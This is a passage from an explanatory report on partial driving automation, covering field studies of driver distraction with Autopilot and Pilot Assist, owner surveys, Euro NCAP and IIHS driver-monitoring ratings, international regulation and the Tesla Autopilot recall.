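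The volunteers are not typical either. Those 48 drivers were aged 20 to 30, and the 24 in the motorcyclist test were aged 23 to 36. Hentati and colleagues note that tests of in-car displays rely mainly on young men. Victor and colleagues recruited a wider range of ages, but all their drivers worked for the company that made the car, which may have made them trust it more.

Victor and colleagues had two test leaders in the car, and being watched may have made drivers more careful than usual. The soft target may have made them less careful, as some of the drivers who crashed said that hitting it would probably not have been dangerous. The 28% crash rate is therefore not an estimate of how often attentive drivers would hit a real stopped car.

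Letting drivers choose when to use the automation can also change the result. Vasta and Biondi describe one study in which drivers had a lower workload with partial automation when the researchers told them to switch it on, but not when the same drivers decided for themselves.

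## How drivers use partial automation in daily driving

A volunteer in an experiment may use partial automation for half an hour, whereas an owner can use it on the same commute for years. To see what happens over longer periods, researchers study footage of ordinary trips from cameras in people's own cars or in cars lent to them. These naturalistic studies show what drivers do when they have no particular reason to expect a hazard. But the drivers choose when to switch the automation on, which makes it harder to tell what the automation caused.

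### Longer looks away

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate and asked them to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. The NTSB cites the study as evidence that drivers' average and longest looks away from the road are both longer with partial automation than in manual driving. The longest looks are the most worrying, because a driver may have only about 5 seconds to see a stopped car and react, as in the Philadelphia crash.

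Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways just before and after they switched Autopilot on. As soon as it was on, glances down and towards the central screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of driving with no hands on the wheel increased by 32%, although Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on it.

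Other studies followed people who were new to a car. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. In *Rinse and repeat*, a follow-up published in a journal in 2025, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) added two groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The table shows how much of their motorway driving time each group spent on tasks that needed eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone or the car's controls.

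| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 drivers | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B, 10 drivers | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C, 9 drivers | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with the automation than without it, but within a month they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The difference from manual driving was statistically significant for group B in the second fortnight and for group C in the first. In the other cases, it could have been due to chance.

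The Volvo checked for hands on the wheel, and group B's drivers kept at least one there almost the whole time. Even so, the share of their Pilot Assist time they spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks rose from 1% to 24%.

Some of these figures rest on very little driving. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), corrected after researchers found errors in their video coding, now reports that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist. In Reagan and colleagues' follow-up, 17 is the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving during the last two weeks. The odds with Pilot Assist were about 10 times as high in those weeks as in the first two. Group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in the last two weeks and had both hands off for 6.2% of that time, or less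 than four minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 17 runs from 3 to 88. The direction of the change is believable, but its size is not well established.

### Learning what the system tolerates

Drivers also learn how a system reacts when they stop paying attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, gave 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot did not use the cabin camera to judge attention. If it detected no force on the steering wheel, it went through several stages:

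1. A grey icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen, with no sound. This stage lasted up to about 15 seconds.
2. The icon turned red, the light flashed faster and a tone sounded, for up to about 10 seconds.
3. Two tones sounded, followed almost at once by a continuous one. The car slowed down, and the driver could not use Autopilot again on that trip.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or one every 3.2 miles. In about half of the first-stage warnings with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect, so the total is not a count of how often people let go of the wheel. The number of warnings also varied widely between drivers.

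| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage warning | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Times a driver lost access to Autopilot | 9 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone and how to avoid or stop the car's warnings. Usually they nudged the wheel, and in 126 cases they used a knee or another part of the body. Turning a dial on the wheel also worked. Drivers who let go again after a warning ended did so about a second sooner than in the first week. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers had in effect been trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" (IIHS's *Drivers quickly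 learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024).

Around the first-stage warnings, the share of time that drivers spent on tasks unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Looks down or over the shoulder also rose by 9 points, but looks at the car's screen fell by 8, so the share of time spent looking at the road probably changed little. Drivers may have made some of the early looks at the screen because they were learning to use an unfamiliar car.

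The first warning could itself take the driver's eyes off the road, because drivers had to look at the screen to read it. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the 10 seconds before the warning, 56% while it was showing and 74% afterwards. A driver who was watching traffic with one hand resting on the wheel would have been better off without it. A system that tracked the driver's gaze with a camera would have had less need to give the warning.

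### Where the warnings helped

The warnings improved some behaviour. The rate of warnings that went beyond the first stage fell by 64% in a month, so drivers were less likely to ignore a warning for 15 seconds. They also had no hands on the wheel 35% of the time in the 10 seconds after a first-stage warning, down from 48% in the 10 seconds before.

Losing access to Autopilot may have had a stronger effect, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. That driver had fewer lockouts and responded faster as the month went on. Three of the four drivers who lost access tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within 2 seconds, which suggests that slowing the car would not have deterred them on its own. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first warning appeared, so at least some drivers may have thought they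 were doing what the car required.

Volvo made its warnings more insistent in July 2018, with an icon that went from amber to red and tones that became more urgent. Group C, which drove the updated cars, took both hands off the wheel for about 4 seconds at a time, compared with 11 seconds for group A in its last two weeks. An earlier update had also let drivers steer more before the lane centring cut out, so either change could explain the difference. Group C still ate and used the car's controls after both changes.

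The experiments with stricter reminders showed much the same pattern, with fewer long looks away and more short ones. This is a partial success for the requirement to monitor attention. A driver who looks away four times for 5 seconds has more chances to notice a hazard than one who looks away once for 20 seconds, unless the glances back at the road are as brief as they were in San Antonio.

### What owners believe

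Surveys can capture what drivers think the car will do, which cameras cannot record. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 604 people who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving in some conditions, while the other two required hands on the wheel.

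| Owners who | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are comfortable letting the car drive itself without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Think texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| Think texting is safe with the system off | 2% | 3% | 2% |
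| Have had to step in suddenly after the car did something unexpected | 25% | 48% | 23% |

None of these systems can drive without supervision, so the first row shows a failure to make their limits clear, which was much greater for some systems than for others. Owners may understate their bad habits, so the true figures for texting could be higher.

The high figure for Super Cruise is surprising because that system tracked the driver's eyes with a camera and ProPILOT Assist did not. Better monitoring evidently does not ensure that drivers understand why they have to watch. It might even reassure them, and drivers who are allowed to let go of the wheel may think the car can manage without them. Among owners who had needed to step in suddenly, about half of those with Super Cruise had a hand on the wheel the last time it happened, compared with about three-quarters of the others.

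Nearly all the Super Cruise owners who were comfortable not watching the road were comfortable doing so on free-flowing motorways. Among the equivalent Autopilot owners, 43% included slow local roads, where pedestrians and junctions are common. About 18% of all the Autopilot owners in the survey were therefore comfortable not watching on slow local roads, compared with about 12% of Super Cruise owners and 3% of ProPILOT Assist owners.

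The owners also differed. Super Cruise owners were older, Autopilot owners were younger, and both groups had more men than the ProPILOT Assist group. Mueller and colleagues could not separate the effects of the cars from those of the people who buy them. The three groups reported fairly similar amounts of texting while driving manually, and the large gaps appeared only with the systems on. A general difference in recklessness would not produce that pattern, but one group could still be more trusting of technology.

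Among surveyed owners who had been doing something else when a reminder appeared, about a third of those with Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist said they now did it less often. Of those with Super Cruise, 7% said they did it less and 10% said they did it more. A few owners had defeated the check, for example by strapping a water bottle to the wheel. But more than half of all owners called reminders extremely helpful, and few who had received one found it more than slightly annoying. Manufacturers therefore have some room to make reminders stricter without losing customers.

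### Names, marketing and first impressions

Some of these beliefs may form before the first drive. In the Tesla study, Mueller and colleagues suggest that a system's name, advertising and capabilities together lead some drivers to expect a car that drives itself. They cite research by Abraham and colleagues (2017) and Teoh (2020) on the effect of names.

The owner survey shows that a system's name does not fully explain how drivers use it. "Autopilot" sounds more like a replacement for the driver than "Super Cruise" does, yet Super Cruise owners were more willing to stop watching the road. But a survey of owners is a poor test of names, because each name comes with a different car, different buyers and months of experience. A fairer test would describe one system under several names to people who have never used it, though it would measure only their first impressions.

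The Volvo study by Reagan and colleagues allows a rough, unplanned comparison of two ways to introduce drivers to partial automation. Before the trial, groups A and B received an introduction based largely on Volvo's own scripts, which emphasised where the system works and what it cannot do. Group C heard mainly about its benefits, and a researcher demonstrated it before the volunteers tried it. Group C then used the automation more and was heavily distracted while using it from the first fortnight. This is consistent with promotion encouraging overreliance. However, group C also had newer software and drove more than twice as many hours on motorways, so the introduction may explain little of the difference.

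Owners can also be wrong about things that no advertisement mentions. In a later IIHS survey, most drivers believed that their system would stay on when they made small steering corrections, whether or not it did, although they could have checked by turning the wheel. A more modest name would not correct this mistake or tell drivers how a car travelling at 70 mph responds to a stationary vehicle. The case for honest names is that they avoid adding to the confusion, but there is much less evidence that they make drivers watch the road.

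### Do distracted drivers choose automation?

People who like to text at the wheel may be more likely to use automation. If so, researchers who compared users with non-users would mistake existing habits for an effect of automation. The camera studies avoid this problem by filming the same people with and without automation, so habitual texters are included in both conditions.

Drivers also choose when to use Autopilot. Someone might switch it on because a message has just arrived, or because the road is empty and eating a sandwich seems safe. Drivers also tend to take over before roadworks, bends and bad weather, where they would concentrate anyway. The sudden change that Morando and colleagues recorded could therefore mean that Autopilot tempted the owners to let go of the wheel, or that they switched it on because they already wanted to let go.

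Easy roads alone probably do not explain why drivers were more distracted with Pilot Assist. Drivers also use adaptive cruise control on open motorways, but in the first Volvo trial, Reagan and colleagues found that distraction with cruise control alone was similar to manual driving or lower. This comparison is only a partial check, because a driver who wants free hands would naturally choose the system that steers.

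Between the first and second fortnights, distraction in manual driving rose in two of the three Volvo groups, A and C. It fell slightly in group B, by an amount that could be chance. If drivers were only postponing texting and eating until they used automation, total distraction would not have risen, and manual driving should have become more attentive in all three groups. The rise in groups A and C might only mean that people relaxed in a borrowed car, since no group drove the same Volvo without automation for comparison.

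Reagan and colleagues think that some cautious drivers tried Pilot Assist and then gave it up, which could also explain why distraction grew over time. Suppose half the drivers are distracted 5% of the time with automation, the other half are distracted 25% of the time, and all use it equally. The average is 15%. If the cautious half stop using it, the average rises to 25% although no driver has become more distracted.

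Researchers can decide where drivers use the automation instead of leaving the choice to them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) had 30 people drive two sections of motorway both manually and with automation, then filmed their commutes for six to eight weeks. In similar tests that Reagan and colleagues cite, drivers retested after about six weeks with the cars had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, which suggests that automation does not make everyone relax. However, workload on a set route does not show what drivers do when they are alone on the way home and the phone rings.

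Filming the same drivers with automation on and off shows that the extra distraction is not merely a result of distracted people being drawn to automation. It does not show how much of that distraction the automation causes and how much occurs because drivers turn it on when they already want to do something else. Designers have to deal with both, because a driver who switches on Autopilot in order to text is still relying on it to watch the road.

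### From attention to crashes

These studies measure drivers' glances, hand use, side tasks and beliefs, but are far too small to measure crashes. At the US rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the 14 Tesla drivers would together be expected to have 0.04 crashes in the 12,161 miles they drove with Autopilot on. One expected crash would require about 25 times that distance, and more on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

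Research has repeatedly linked handling a phone or other object during manual driving to a higher crash risk. The link is less certain with partial automation, because the car keeps its lane and its distance while the driver looks away. Reagan and colleagues accept that, all else being equal, the same distraction should be safer with this support than without it. But drivers also take on more distraction when they have the support, which could cancel out that advantage. This is one possible explanation for why Cicchino did not find a clear benefit from partial automation in crash rates.

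*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) presents a statistical model of where drivers look, based on 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off in a non-critical situation. Engineers could combine these glance patterns with simulated hazards and count how often the driver looks up too late. The result would depend on how drivers behave in an emergency, which the 290 cases cannot show.

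Manufacturers are better placed to make the connection because their cars can report on far more driving than any research fleet. But the NTSB found that Ford had not designed its cars to report whether an airbag had deployed, and that the company learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum post.

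## Human-centred requirements in safety ratings and law

Testing whether a car monitors attention well enough requires a limit on how long a driver may look away. Ford set its limit at 5 seconds and reset the timer after a 0.2-second look at the road, so its software classed the San Antonio driver as attentive just before he hit a stationary car. Rating organisations and governments have set their own limits, some of which are stricter.

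### How Euro NCAP tests attention

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) gives cars up to five stars for safety. The rating is voluntary (ETSC, *Euro NCAP*, 2026), but manufacturers compete for stars. In 2026 driver monitoring became worth 25 points. Drowsiness and distraction alerts had previously earned 2 (Auto Express, *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*), although the rest of the scoring changed too.

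Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) covers three kinds of distraction:

- Long distraction is a single look away from the road. The car must react once it has lasted 3 to 4 seconds.
- Short distraction is a series of looks away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period.
- Phone use means repeated looks at a phone, for instance in the driver's lap, on the dashboard or at the top of the steering wheel.

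According to the NTSB, the driver has to look at the road for 2 seconds to reset the 10-second count, ten times as long as Ford required. Under the July 2026 protocol, the episode ends when the driver has looked at the road long enough to understand the situation fully, and each manufacturer declares how long that is.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) explains how laboratories check these claims:

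1. At least two months before testing, the manufacturer sends Euro NCAP a file on how its system detects each kind of distraction.
2. Euro NCAP randomly picks at least half of the places a driver might look, such as the central screen or the passenger footwell.
3. The test driver puts on a randomly chosen accessory that could obstruct the camera's view of the face.
4. The driver travels in a straight line at 20 to 80 km/h, watches the road for 4 seconds and then looks at the chosen place. In some tests the whole head turns, and in others little more than the eyes move.
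5. The laboratory times the warning. It allows an error of 0.2 seconds for a long look and 2 seconds for a series of short ones.

A system that detects head movements but not eye movements loses the points for eye movements. It must also work for drivers aged 16 to 80 and for all skin tones, which makes the European Commission's fairness principle testable. Much of the evidence that a system meets this requirement comes from the manufacturer's own file.

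Euro NCAP may also withhold points if a car gives so many warnings that drivers would find the system unacceptable. To check this, laboratory staff drive each car on public roads and note irrelevant alerts. The system should not, for example, treat a driver checking a mirror like one reading a message. Seeing Machines, which sells this technology, warns in *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) that cameras have difficulty telling the two apart because the places drivers look at are often close together.

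A car earns only half the points for warning a driver who looks at something unrelated to driving. To earn the other half, its collision warning or emergency braking must respond at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted, and the car must switch to this setting within 1 second of the driver looking away. The earlier response helps even a driver who ignores alarms. A manufacturer that provides this setting may let the driver silence distraction warnings for the rest of the trip after acknowledging the first one.

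### The San Antonio crash under these criteria

The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well above Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds. It added the 4 seconds of looking away recorded in the last 5 seconds to the 5 to 8 seconds before each of his two warnings.

But the first warning came 29 seconds before the crash, so the look that triggered it must have begun at least 34 seconds before, and at least 4 seconds of that look fall outside the 30-second period. The confirmed time he looked away within the period is 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 seconds, exactly the limit. He may well have looked away for longer, but the car saved no continuous record of his gaze before the last 5 seconds.

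The missing data also make it uncertain when a 10-second count with a 2-second reset would have triggered a warning.

| What the driver may have done | When the count would have reached 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| Did not look at the road for 2 seconds between the two warnings | At least 8 seconds before impact, by the time of Ford's second warning |
| Looked at the road for 2 seconds between the two warnings, but not after the second | Possibly never, because the count could have stood at just over 9 seconds on impact |
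| Looked at the road for 2 seconds between the two warnings, and again after the second | Possibly never, because the count could have stood at 5 seconds at the second warning, and after restarting it would have reached 5 seconds at most |

The limit on single looks would more certainly have made a difference. With a threshold of 4 seconds instead of 5, the second warning would have come at least 9 seconds before impact, about 300 metres from the Honda. Ford's second warning came 8 seconds before impact, at about 267 metres.

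A car that met the criteria would also have switched to an earlier-braking setting about 4 seconds before impact, during the driver's 1.4-second look at the screen. It would have stayed in that setting, because Euro NCAP requires the driver to look at the road continuously for at least 1 second before the car switches back, and his looks at the road lasted 0.4 seconds at most. At his speed, braking 0.2 seconds earlier means starting to brake about 7 metres sooner. However, this would have helped only if the car had detected the Honda, and the laboratories test the braking change at 30 to 80 km/h, while the Ford was travelling at 120 km/h.

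Euro NCAP's phone test might not have exposed the weakness in the Philadelphia crash. The test covers a phone held in front of the windscreen to the left or right, but not in the centre of the driver's view. A car could therefore earn full marks and still register a driver as watching the road when they are looking at a phone held directly in front of it.

### More assistance, more engagement

Euro NCAP grades partial automation separately from the stars. In Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car receives one score out of 100 for how much it assists and another for how well it engages the driver. Only the lower score counts:

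assistance competence = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement)

A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement therefore gets 60, so better steering will not raise its grade. This scoring penalises the combination that NHTSA criticised in Autopilot, of high assistance and weak checks on driver engagement.

The engagement score has four equal parts: information for buyers, displays that show what the system is doing, driver monitoring, and the car's response when the driver steers. The system's name is worth up to 10 points. A name containing "assist" gets all 10. A name that suggests more automation than the car provides, such as one containing "auto" or "pilot", gets none, and any other name gets 5. By these rules, "BlueCruise" would get 5 points and "Autopilot" none.

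The score is generous to systems whose names don't exaggerate what they can do, because a clear handbook earns only 5 points and there is little evidence that such a name keeps drivers watching the road. More research supports the parts of the score that cover monitoring and steering. These parts also affect the star rating, because a car with partial automation gets no driver-monitoring points towards its stars unless it earns at least half the points for each.

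### The IIHS safeguard ratings

The American ratings began with IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). They assess the safeguards around partial automation rather than how well the car steers. To test them, engineers cover the camera, hide the driver's face, look down and take their hands off the wheel. If the system allows hands-free driving, they also hold a foam block the size of a phone. In these conditions, the automation should not start, or should alert the driver if it is already on.

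For a driver who stops paying attention, IIHS sets three deadlines:

- Within 10 seconds, the car should warn the driver in two ways, such as by sound and on a display.
- Within 20 seconds, it should add a third kind of warning or begin to slow down.
- Within 35 seconds, it should be slowing down in any case. It should also call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

These deadlines are much looser than Euro NCAP's. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 300 metres in 10 seconds.

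IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists further conditions for a good rating. Drivers must start or confirm every lane change and be able to steer without switching off lane centring. The automation must not work above 80 mph or with emergency braking turned off.

IIHS rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In January 2026 its ratings page still listed these results, even though manufacturers had changed some of the software. The table shows five of the ratings.

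| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Steering with the driver | Safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good | Good |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good | Poor |
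| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The NTSB wrote that IIHS had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems. This is true of driver monitoring, where no manufacturer scored higher than Ford, but IIHS rated the system poor overall.

IIHS published the rating nine days after the Philadelphia crash, and had already found in testing that BlueCruise did not detect when a driver's hands were busy with something else. The poor score for safety features fits the NTSB's later criticism that drivers could turn off emergency braking while BlueCruise was running. But the deadlines for reminders apply to a driver who stays disengaged, so BlueCruise could earn top marks for its reminders and still miss the San Antonio driver's repeated short glances.

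Manufacturers have less reason to act on IIHS's safeguard ratings than on Euro NCAP's ratings. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) does not list the safeguard rating among the requirements for Top Safety Pick, the institute's basic award, so a car with poor safeguards can still win it.

### Rules about people and rules about driving

Some rules specify the human interface, meaning how the car informs, monitors and responds to a person. Others specify driving performance, such as which obstacles the car must avoid. A partially automated car needs both kinds of rule, because a driver who is watching the road may still expect the car to brake.

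The US standard for automatic emergency braking that takes effect in September 2029 is a performance rule. According to the NTSB, cars must completely avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, including a stationary one at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph they only have to brake, with no minimum reduction in speed. The standard would have required a car to avoid the Philadelphia collision at the 45 mph speed limit, but not at the 72 mph the Ford was travelling. The protection the standard gives therefore depends partly on whether the automation lets drivers speed.

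Tests of driving performance can also reveal limits that a driver would not discover. In Euro NCAP's current tests of adaptive cruise control, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 130 km/h (about 81 mph). Such a test would expose a limit like the 65 mph cut-off in Ford's cruise control. Neither IIHS nor NHTSA's rating programme tests cruise control this way.

### The European Union and the United Nations

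The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver or the automation is steering. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, the car must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at lower speeds down to 20 km/h. These limits apply to each look separately, so the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen, all shorter than 2 seconds, would not have triggered a warning.

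The UN's vehicle regulations apply in the EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States or China. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers partial automation. It requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. If the driver does not respond to warnings, the car must make them more urgent and eventually come to a stop. The regulation relies heavily on such interface rules, but it also governs how the car performs manoeuvres such as lane changes.

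UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 driving on motorways and similar roads. After requesting a takeover, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts slowing to a stop. This is longer than the 7 seconds used in many takeover experiments and within the 5 to 15 seconds researchers have recommended. The system must also avoid causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. In some situations, such as a car cutting in, a collision counts as preventable if a model of a skilled human driver would have avoided it.

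UN negotiators scheduled broader rules for Levels 3 to 5 for adoption in June 2026. These rules put less weight on fixed tests and require a manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. The manufacturer must then keep monitoring the vehicles on the road. This approach suits driverless cars, which face too many situations for any list of tests to cover, but it depends on regulators who can find the gaps in a manufacturer's argument.

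### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles intended to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, but it is harder to measure because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers.

The Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives itself, while a person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives in that mode. This avoids some of the unfairness of Elish's moral crumple zone, although the person can become responsible again after a takeover request. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself. The government planned to have the whole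 system working in the second half of 2027.

China has concentrated on cars that ordinary buyers already own. In April 2025 its industry ministry told manufacturers not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance systems could do. That September it published a draft compulsory standard for partial automation that would apply from 2027. The draft combined interface rules, including checks on the driver's hands and gaze, with track and public-road tests of the car's driving. Of these approaches, it comes closest to treating the driver and the software as one system.

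### What the United States has left undone

No US standard specifies how a car with partial automation must monitor its driver. The Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5, so it excludes the cars that depend most on a person's attention. The NTSB has been asking for change since 2017, and it reviewed the outcome of its earlier requests in its report on the BlueCruise crashes.

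| Year | Request | Outcome by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Define what data cars should record about automation in a crash | Closed as unacceptable and replaced |
| 2017 | Make new cars record those data | Closed as unacceptable and replaced |
| 2017 | Make manufacturers report crashes and miles driven with automation on, in a standard format | Closed as unacceptable, although the Standing General Order covers part of it |
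| 2020 | Develop standards for driver monitoring | Closed as acceptable for NHTSA because of its research, and as unacceptable for SAE International, which did not respond |
| 2020 | Require driver monitoring that meets those standards | Closed as acceptable and replaced, although no such rule exists |
| 2022 | Require technology that detects drunk drivers and limits their driving | Repeated |

NHTSA was still researching driver monitoring, and the NTSB replaced its two older requests with a more specific one. "Acceptable" in this table therefore does not mean that NHTSA did what the NTSB wanted.

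In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that avoids the two weaknesses found in Ford's system. It also asked NHTSA to require cars to record when the automation was on and to notify the manufacturer after a crash. It requested replies within 90 days.

NHTSA had planned to consider adding data on partial automation to the rules for crash recorders, but dropped the plan in 2025. In the EU, new models have had to record the status of their safety systems since July 2022.

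US crash reports show the effect of letting manufacturers decide how to collect crash data. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total, while no other car maker reported more than 99. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and the NTSB thinks differences between the systems alone cannot explain so large a gap.

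An act of Congress does not guarantee a rule either. A 2021 law gave the Department of Transportation until November 2024 to issue a rule requiring drunk-driving prevention technology in new cars. The department missed the deadline, and its published plans gave no date for a final rule. The technology is meant to stop drivers like the one in Philadelphia, who had been drinking.

Voluntary agreements have sometimes worked better. On 2 December 2026, IIHS reported that manufacturers had met the final goal of their pledge to fit automatic emergency braking. That feature reduces crashes and companies can advertise it, but stricter driver monitoring mostly stops customers from doing something they enjoy, so manufacturers have less reason to adopt it voluntarily.

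### Whether detailed rules hold back better designs

Manufacturers can object that rules based on today's cars will block better ones. A regulator writing a detailed standard in 2016 might have specified how much force a driver must apply to the steering wheel, which would have given companies less reason to develop driver-monitoring cameras. Euro NCAP's limits could now favour eye-tracking over steering that keeps drivers involved, even if such steering prevented more crashes.

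Companies can also design cars for the test. A Euro NCAP representative told Auto Express that "everyone knows how to do it", referring to earning five stars. From 2026 the organisation therefore varies its test scenarios to check whether a car still performs when conditions change slightly.

Regulators can allow new designs by specifying a result and accepting different ways to achieve it. Euro NCAP gives points for other methods of detecting short distraction, and it accepts alternatives to physical buttons if drivers can find them by touch and feel them respond. It also revises its protocols often, which is harder for legislators to do with laws.

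But this flexibility makes assessors rely more on manufacturers for information. In Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?*, Palao, a Euro NCAP representative, complained that Tesla was developing Full Self-Driving without collaborating with the organisation. Palao did not know how the system decides that a driver's eyes are on the road, and suggested a driver might fool it by watching a film on a phone fixed to the steering wheel.

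General goals are also easy to postpone. In 2020 the NTSB asked for standards that would "minimize driver disengagement", and six years later the United States had none. Precise minimums make the most sense for failures that investigators have already documented. For example, a rule that cars must count a driver's short glances away from the road over a 30-second period would address the weakness in Ford's timer without requiring a camera or specifying its position.

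## Crashes and violations after systems were redesigned

Ratings and new standards mostly affect future cars, but a recall can change cars already on the road. A company can now update the software in millions of them without a visit to a garage. If better attention checks or driving software prevent accidents, crashes should become less frequent after such an update.

NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether a recall fixed a defect. It has opened one for Tesla's Autopilot and one for Waymo's driverless taxis.

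### How a before-and-after comparison goes wrong

The comparison is between two crash rates:

rate ratio = (crashes after ÷ miles after) ÷ (crashes before ÷ miles before)

A ratio of 0.5 means that the rate halved. The update may not be the reason, because several other things can change at the same time:

- Mileage. If stricter warnings annoy drivers and they use the system half as much, crashes with the system on can halve although each mile is as dangerous as before.
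- Other updates. Companies release new software every few weeks, so a change to the warnings may arrive together with a change to the braking.
- Reporting. Rule changes like that of June 2025 alter the number of reported crashes.
- Return to the average. A fleet that averages four violations a month will occasionally have nine by chance. If the company updates its software after the bad month, the next month will probably be closer to four even if the update did nothing.

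Comparing updated cars with similar cars not yet updated, over the same weeks, removes most of these problems. Neither NHTSA nor the companies have published such a comparison for any of the three cases below.

### What the Autopilot recall changed

Tesla filed the recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings about NHTSA's analysis of 956 Autopilot crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes a five-part remedy.

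| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers did not notice that Autosteer had switched off | An option to start Autopilot with one pull instead of two. With this option on, overriding the steering also switches off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold, and drivers can reverse it |
| Drivers used Autopilot off the motorway | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic controls | Does not stop drivers from using Autopilot there |
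| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring just after it starts | Tesla later changed how sensitive this monitoring was |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether the cabin camera is available | Affects only drivers who repeatedly fail the checks |
| Warnings were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the central screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

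All five are changes to the human interface. None of them helps Autopilot to detect a stopped lorry or brake for it.

The second change is a weak form of the requirement to restrict use to suitable conditions. Tesla designed Autosteer for motorways and similar roads without junctions, but drivers could still use it elsewhere after the recall. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in which a Model Y hit a lorry that was turning across a rural highway. The junction had no traffic controls, so stricter checks near such controls would have made no difference, but restricting Autopilot to roads without cross traffic would have prevented its use there.

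The suspension probably affects few people. In the month-long study by Mueller and colleagues, only one of the 14 drivers had enough lockouts to reach the new limit. The suspension also doesn't affect drivers who pass the attention checks without watching the road. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's old attention requirements.

### Twenty crashes with the remedy installed

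NHTSA opened its recall query on 25 April 2024. By then it had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, with no injuries or deaths recorded in its summary. They fell into the same three groups as the crashes that had led to the recall:

- In nine, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path.
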